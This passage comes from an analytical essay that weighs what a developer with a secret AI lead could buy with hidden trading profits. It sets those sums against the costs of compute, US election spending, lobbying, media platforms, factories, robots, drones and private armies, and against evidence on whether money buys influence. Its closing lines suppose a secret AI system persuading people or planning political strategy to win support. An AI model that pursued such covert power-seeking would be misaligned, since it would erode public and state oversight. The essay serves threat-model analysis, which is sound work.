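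The holder could try to outbid other customers. SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200. At that price, $2.4 billion would rent about 120 megawatts of GB300s for four months, compared with 310 megawatts at the advertised price. Providers have also been able to choose among customers, and they prefer long contracts with a large payment in advance. A provider that asked for 20% of a four-year contract up front would be asking for nearly ten months' rent. AI developers have also been renewing their contracts on old chips, so few GPUs return to the market.

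Buying existing capacity requires an owner willing to sell. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and most of them either compete with the holder or have promised the chips to customers. A smaller cloud company might sell itself, especially after the fall in AI shares in 2026. But the buyer would take on its existing contracts, so the chips would still serve those customers, and a regulator might need months to approve the deal.

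A developer as rich as Anthropic can use money it already has to rent whatever chips it can find on the first day, so profits from a secret lead would replace some of that money but wouldn't get it chips any sooner. Earnings matter more to a small group without much capital, but its earnings would also be much smaller. A group that turned $100 million into $148 million in four months could use its profit to rent about 3,000 GB300s for the next four months. That would be plenty for running a trading system, but far too few to compete in training the strongest models.

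### How much research the extra chips would add

Forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the holder is that size and uses three-fifths of its compute for research, as Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests, its research share is about 3.3 gigawatts. The middle case, with a two-month wait, adds about 0.31 gigawatts to that for the last two months, an increase of nearly 10%.

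If research sped up in proportion to computing capacity, the holder would gain about six days over the four-month window. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because researchers also need ideas and time, and doubling the chips rarely doubles the pace. Over twelve months, the same calculation gives about a month. In the high case, it gives three and a half months, but the holder would have to rent more than a gigawatt at the usual price when almost no capacity is available.

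A developer could get the same 0.31 gigawatts on the first day by reassigning about a seventh of the chips that serve its customers. Since the chips would work for all four months, the gain would be about 12 days. At Anthropic's recent sales, the lost revenue would be about $3 billion, which is more than the hidden work would earn in the middle case. But a company with over $100 billion in cash can afford that, and reassigning chips avoids both the wait and the search for spare capacity. The main obstacles are that the developer may not control machines run by cloud companies and that some customers may leave for good.

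These figures weaken the case for trading in secret to pay for compute, at least for a developer that already has billions. They don't affect Mollick's narrower claim about quick money, since a trader may want the money for something else. They also strengthen the case for using a lead for research, but only on chips the leader already has. This gives the largest developers an advantage that a smaller company couldn't buy with a few months of profits.

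## What political influence and physical assets cost

A few billion dollars would buy a leading AI developer little extra compute, but it is a large sum in politics. The best figures come from the United States, where federal law requires candidates, political committees and lobbyists to report their spending.

### What American politics costs

Shortly before the 2024 federal elections, the research group OpenSecrets forecast that the races for president and Congress would cost at least $15.9 billion (CNN, 2024), including $5.5 billion for the presidential race (PBS, *The cost of this election*, 2024). Counts made after the vote were a little lower. WENY's *final spend numbers for 2024 elections* gives $15.5 billion, or $14.8 billion by the count of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports. Candidates' own campaigns spent only about a third of the money.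 Congressional candidates spent $3.7 billion over two years (FEC, *Congressional Candidate Table 1*), and presidential candidates spent over $1.3 billion in the first 21 months of the election cycle (FEC, *Statistical Summary of 21-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle*, 2025). Parties and outside groups spent most of the rest.

OpenSecrets expected the 2026 midterm elections to cost $11.9 billion, about 30% more than the previous midterm record, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million*. The tracking firm AdImpact put advertising alone at more than $12 billion, according to Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). AdImpact's figure can exceed the OpenSecrets total because it also covers state and local races. Campaigns and committees had raised over $15 billion by October, according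 to KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026), but that sum probably counts some dollars twice, since committees pass money to one another.

Elon Musk was the largest donor, having given $445.6 million by mid-October, according to a New York Times ranking summarised in NDTV's *Who Is Funding 2026 US Midterms?*. The industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein came next with about $150 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116.4 million together with their firm. The Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute, found that the 40 largest individual donors had given $2.4 billion, according to Common Dreams' *'Oligarchy Is on the Ballot'*. Adjusted for inflation, that was eight times what the top 40 had given by the same point in 2014.

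In the middle case, a four-month secret lead also earns $2.4 billion after chip costs, enough for its holder to have matched all 40 of those donors combined. Even in the low case, donating the roughly $0.1 billion earned would have put the holder among the country's ten largest donors.

The AI industry's political budgets are smaller still. The industry works mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not give to or coordinate with candidates. Two opposing networks dominated in 2026. Public First, which is partly funded by Anthropic and wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which is backed by Andreessen and wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake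 spent $166 million, more than both networks combined. Total corporate spending on federal politics reached a record $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*.

Companies also pay lobbyists to make their case to officials year-round. Federal lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and above $5 billion according to OpenSecrets figures reported by The Hilltop (2026). Both totals are uncertain because a client and its lobbying firm can each report the same payment (Washington Examiner, *The New Golden Age of lobbying*).

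AI companies account for very little of this spending. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, each a company record (Exame, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*). Anthropic's lobbying that quarter cost about as much as half an hour of its compute.

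The holder of a secret lead could therefore outspend any single participant in American politics, but not all of them together. The middle case for a twelve-month lead, $8.3 billion, is about 70% of what the 2026 midterms cost.

### Whether campaign money wins votes

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors prefer to back likely winners, so the pattern alone does not show that money wins votes. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Steven Levitt, 1994) compares House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. The candidates' talents and the district stayed much the same, so changes in spending between races gave a cleaner test. An extra $100,000, roughly $250,000 in today's money, won a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

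At that rate, a candidate who is four points behind would need at least $1.5 million to catch up. The cost in a close race would be much higher, because both sides have already bought the most useful advertising. Outside groups also pay more for the same airtime, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election but can charge super PACs market rates.

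Field experiments have found even smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), combined 49 experiments in which campaigns sent canvassers, letters, calls or advertising to randomly chosen voters. Its best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns did change minds in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Contacting voters long before election day also had an effect, but it faded.

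Television advertising seems to do slightly better. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, 2018) compares neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers see different numbers of presidential adverts. A large advantage in advertising (one standard deviation) widened the gap between the parties by about half a point. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011), the Texas governor's campaign let researchers randomise where and when to run about $2 million of advertising. His support rose by several points, but most of the gain had gone within about a week.

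The 2026 election results fit this research fairly well. In three of the most expensive Democratic primaries, the losing side spent far more on television and radio than the winner, according to *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (Axios, 2026). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a congressional primary although Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election, on a South Carolina Senate race, also failed, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Of the 48 candidates the network supported, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

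Small effects can still matter in a close election. Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, and a switch of about 7,000 votes in three districts would have changed the majority. A donor with $2.4 billion could spend $60 million on each of the 40 closest House races, far more than most of them normally cost. No experiment has tested spending on that scale from one source, so its effect is hard to predict.

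The timing of elections is another difficulty. The next regular federal elections are in November 2028, and a twelve-month lead that began in December 2026 would end nearly a year before them. The holder could save the money and donate it later, but by then rivals could be spending too.

### Whether donations change policy

Donors may care more about what politicians do in office than about who wins. Simply comparing donations with votes is misleading here too, because companies give to politicians who already agree with them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against what the donors wanted. Legislators' own beliefs, their parties and their voters explained nearly all of how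 they voted.

*Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, 2020) compared the share prices of companies whose favoured candidate had narrowly won with those of companies whose candidate had narrowly lost. If having a grateful politician in office were worth much to a company, investors would have bid up the first group's shares. The study found no significant gain on average.

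Donations buy meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Some offices, chosen at random, learned that the visitors were donors, and the others learned only that they lived in the district. Senior officials met the donors more than three times as often. The experiment did not follow what the politicians did afterwards, so it does not show whether the meetings changed any votes.

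Estimates of the return on lobbying vary widely. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examined 93 companies that lobbied for a temporary tax cut on foreign profits in 2004 and found that they saved about $220 in tax for each dollar they spent. That figure comes from one successful campaign and treats the whole saving as the result of lobbying. If lobbying always paid that well, Meta's lobbying budget at its latest quarterly pace would bring in over $5 billion a year, and companies would spend far more on it than they do.

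Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) found more modest returns. It covers all the energy policies that came before one Congress, including those that failed. Lobbying spending barely changed the chance that a policy would pass, which makes it an unreliable way to get any particular law, but the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still more than 130%.

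Political influence also depends on well-connected people, and money cannot produce more of them quickly. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had apparently been paying for the connection. The holder of a secret lead could hire such lobbyists within weeks, but its competitors have probably already hired many of the best.

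Stopping a law is easier than passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found no policy change on most of them. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election, telling reporters that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A developer that only wants to avoid new rules therefore needs less influence than one that wants new restrictions on its competitors.

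### Why so little money goes into politics

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. Ansolabehere and colleagues give the example of the defence industry, which donated roughly $10 million around 2000, while the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from it. If $10 million had secured those contracts, a rival could have offered $100 million and still made a large profit.

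They argue that donations are mostly not investments. Individuals give most of the money, in small or moderate sums, because they care about politics and enjoy taking part. On this view, influence looks cheap only because donors buy little of it, and the holder of a secret AI lead could not buy much even with billions.

Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) offer a different explanation in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. An interest group can threaten to fund a politician's opponent, and if the politician complies, the group never has to spend the money. Recorded donations would then show only a small part of the group's influence. A holder known to have $2.4 billion to spare could pressure far more politicians than it could pay for, but they would have to know about the money.

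The AI committees had mixed results in 2026. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state rules that its funders oppose. OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after employees objected. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the committees were changing tactics because of hostility in both parties. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money.

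This suggests that money has the least influence on subjects voters already care about. It may have more on technical rules that get little public attention, such as those on export licences or planning permits for data centres, and an AI developer would face many of these.

### Buying a platform

Someone who finds it hard to buy influence over politicians might instead buy a platform where people discuss politics. Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022 for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. That was 38% above the share price before he disclosed that he owned a large stake. He tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued him, and the sale went through in late October, a little over six months after the offer. Banks lent about $13 billion of the price, and Musk and other investors supplied most of the rest.

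In the high case, a twelve-month lead earns $26.3 billion. Even with another $13 billion in loans, the holder would be almost $5 billion short of Twitter's sale price. Twitter became less valuable after the sale. When Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the platform (by then called X) in March 2025, the deal valued it at $33 billion after subtracting its debts.

Older media cost far less. Jeff Bezos bought the *Washington Post* in 2013 for $250 million, about $350 million in today's money, and the sale took two months. But an owner doesn't control the readers. NPR reported that about 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions when the paper declined to endorse a presidential candidate in 2024.

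Good studies show that media can move opinion a little. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan took advantage of cable companies adding Fox News in some towns before others. Republicans gained between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points in the towns that received the channel by the 2000 election. That is a larger effect than most campaign advertising has, and Fox News had been on the air for only four years.

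Evidence on whether social media feeds change political views is mixed. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but did not change party. People who moved the other way changed very little. A similar three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no significant effect on political attitudes.

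The X experiment lasted exactly as long as the short window, so a platform could have some effect even during a brief lead. But whoever holds the lead would have to own the platform already, because buying one takes longer than that.

### Factories, companies, robots and armies

In 2024, the chip maker TSMC estimated that its first three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. It started building the first in 2021 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024. American chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of two years from the start of construction to production, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021). Intel announced a site in Ohio in January 2022 and planned to open it in 2025, but now expects the first factory to start operating around 2030.

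Buying an existing manufacturer saves construction time, but the buyer usually pays more than market value because shareholders rarely sell at the current price. Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including its debts. The offer was 40% above the market price per share. The purchase took 18 months because one president blocked it and the next approved it with conditions. Ford was worth about $52 billion at the end of 2025, so the same premium would bring its price to about $73 billion. Even that might not be enough, because the Ford family holds special shares with 40% of the votes.

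Robots are cheaper. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and it values the annual market at nearly $17 billion, or about $31,000 per robot. Tools, safety equipment and programming often cost more than the machine, so $100,000 is a reasonable allowance for a working robot. At that price, 10,000 robots would cost $1 billion and would probably take six months to a year to install. Ten thousand is less than 2% of the robots that factories add each year.

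Small drones cost the least. Ukraine has paid about $500 each for the simplest military ones, so a million would cost about $500 million. Ukraine's drone industry made about 2.2 million in 2024, and at that rate a million would take five and a half months. A private buyer would wait longer and could not legally arm them in most countries.

The Netherlands, a fair example of a middle-sized country, spent $23.2 billion on its military in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and European budgets have risen since. A year's budget pays for running forces that the country has spent decades building. The Dutch government ordered new tanks in 2025 and expects the first in 2028.

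### The prices against the sums

The last column of the table shows the smallest net yield that covers each price, out of the low, middle and high cases across the three windows.

| What the money buys | Price | Time to obtain | Smallest total and window that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of lobbying at Meta's pace | $24 million | weeks to hire, years to build contacts | Low, seven weeks ($0.03 billion) |
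| Both AI political networks of 2026 | $117 million | up to two years, until an election | Low, twelve months ($0.4 billion) |
| A national newspaper | $350 million | two months | Low, twelve months ($0.4 billion) |
| Musk's donations in 2026 | $446 million | up to two years, until an election | Middle, seven weeks ($0.8 billion) |
| A million small drones | $0.5 billion | six months or more | Middle, seven weeks ($0.8 billion) |
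| 10,000 working industrial robots | $1 billion | six to twelve months | Middle, four months ($2.4 billion) |
| All federal lobbying in 2025 | $5.3 billion | a year | High, four months ($8.0 billion) |
| The whole 2026 midterm elections | $11.9 billion | up to two years, until an election | High, twelve months ($26.3 billion) |
| US Steel | $14.9 billion | 18 months | High, twelve months ($26.3 billion) |
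| An advanced chip factory | $22 billion | two to four years | High, twelve months ($26.3 billion) |
| A year of the Dutch armed forces | $23 billion | decades to build | High, twelve months ($26.3 billion) |
| Twitter | $44 billion | six months | None |
| Ford | $73 billion | a year or more | None |

The holder could afford the chip factory, the steelmaker or the armed forces only in the high case for twelve months, which requires it to sell every hour of its agents' work at $50. Any one of them would use up more than half of the money.

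As with compute, the asset has to arrive before the lead ends. Robots that take six months to install would arrive too late in a four-month lead. In a twelve-month lead, the middle case brings in about $4 billion during the first six months, more than enough to buy 10,000 robots. The chip factory and US Steel would arrive too late under all three lead lengths.

These limits matter less to a developer that is already rich. Anthropic, with its $131 billion, could have bought any single item in the table without a secret lead. Yet it and its competitors spend little on politics and own hardly any factories, which suggests that something other than a lack of cash holds them back.

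### Owning an asset and controlling it

Governments can limit how owners use almost everything in the table. To get approval for its purchase of U.S. Steel, Nippon Steel had to give the US government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a chip maker that the Chinese company Wingtech had bought for about $3.6 billion. In September 2025 the government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, and a week later a court suspended the company's chief executive. China then stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November. Although Wingtech legally owned Nexperia throughout, the two governments decided what its factories could do and sell.

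Armed force shows most clearly that having enough money for something doesn't mean a private buyer can get it. The Russian state paid the private military company Wagner about $1 billion in the year to May 2023, according to Vladimir Putin. Earnings in the middle case for a four-month lead would cover that twice. But Wagner depended on the state for its heavy weapons and its permission to operate. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, mutinied in June 2023, gave up within about a day and died in a plane crash two months later. The United States and European countries would not allow a private buyer to start building such a force.

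Robots and drones also depend on the state, though less visibly. They need electricity, spare parts and places to operate, and officials can cut off any of these. An owner who respected the law could still have considerable influence, for example by employing thousands of people in a district whose representative wants to protect their jobs. But that influence depends on official consent, and the owner would lose most of it in a direct conflict with the state.

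Politics offers the best support for Mollick's and Abramovitch's view. If the trading works, a few months of secret profits would make their owner the largest political donor in the country, able to spend the money without any investor's approval. A small group with the right to keep its earnings would have much less to spend. If it turned $100 million into $148 million in four months, the $48 million gain could pay for two years of lobbying at Meta's pace. If the group gave it all to campaigns instead, it would rank near the bottom of the top 20 donors.

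Ball's case for openness grows stronger as the purchases get larger. A developer with visible growth can pay with its own shares, as xAI did when it bought X, but a secret lead doesn't raise the value of a developer's shares because buyers don't know about it. Large purchases also need approval from regulators, who would ask where the money came from. A developer that sells openly also has customers and employees to speak up for it, which may influence politicians more than donations do.

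The limits on ownership support the view that money is not the main path to power. Forethought's scenario of a company that builds a huge industrial base assumes trillions of dollars, while the high case for twelve months earns about $25 billion. A holder of the lead who wanted to act against a state's wishes would need officials, soldiers or voters on its side, and research on campaigns and lobbying suggests that few of them can be won over with money alone. If a secret system could persuade people or plan political strategy far better than experts do, it might gain support that donations could not buy.
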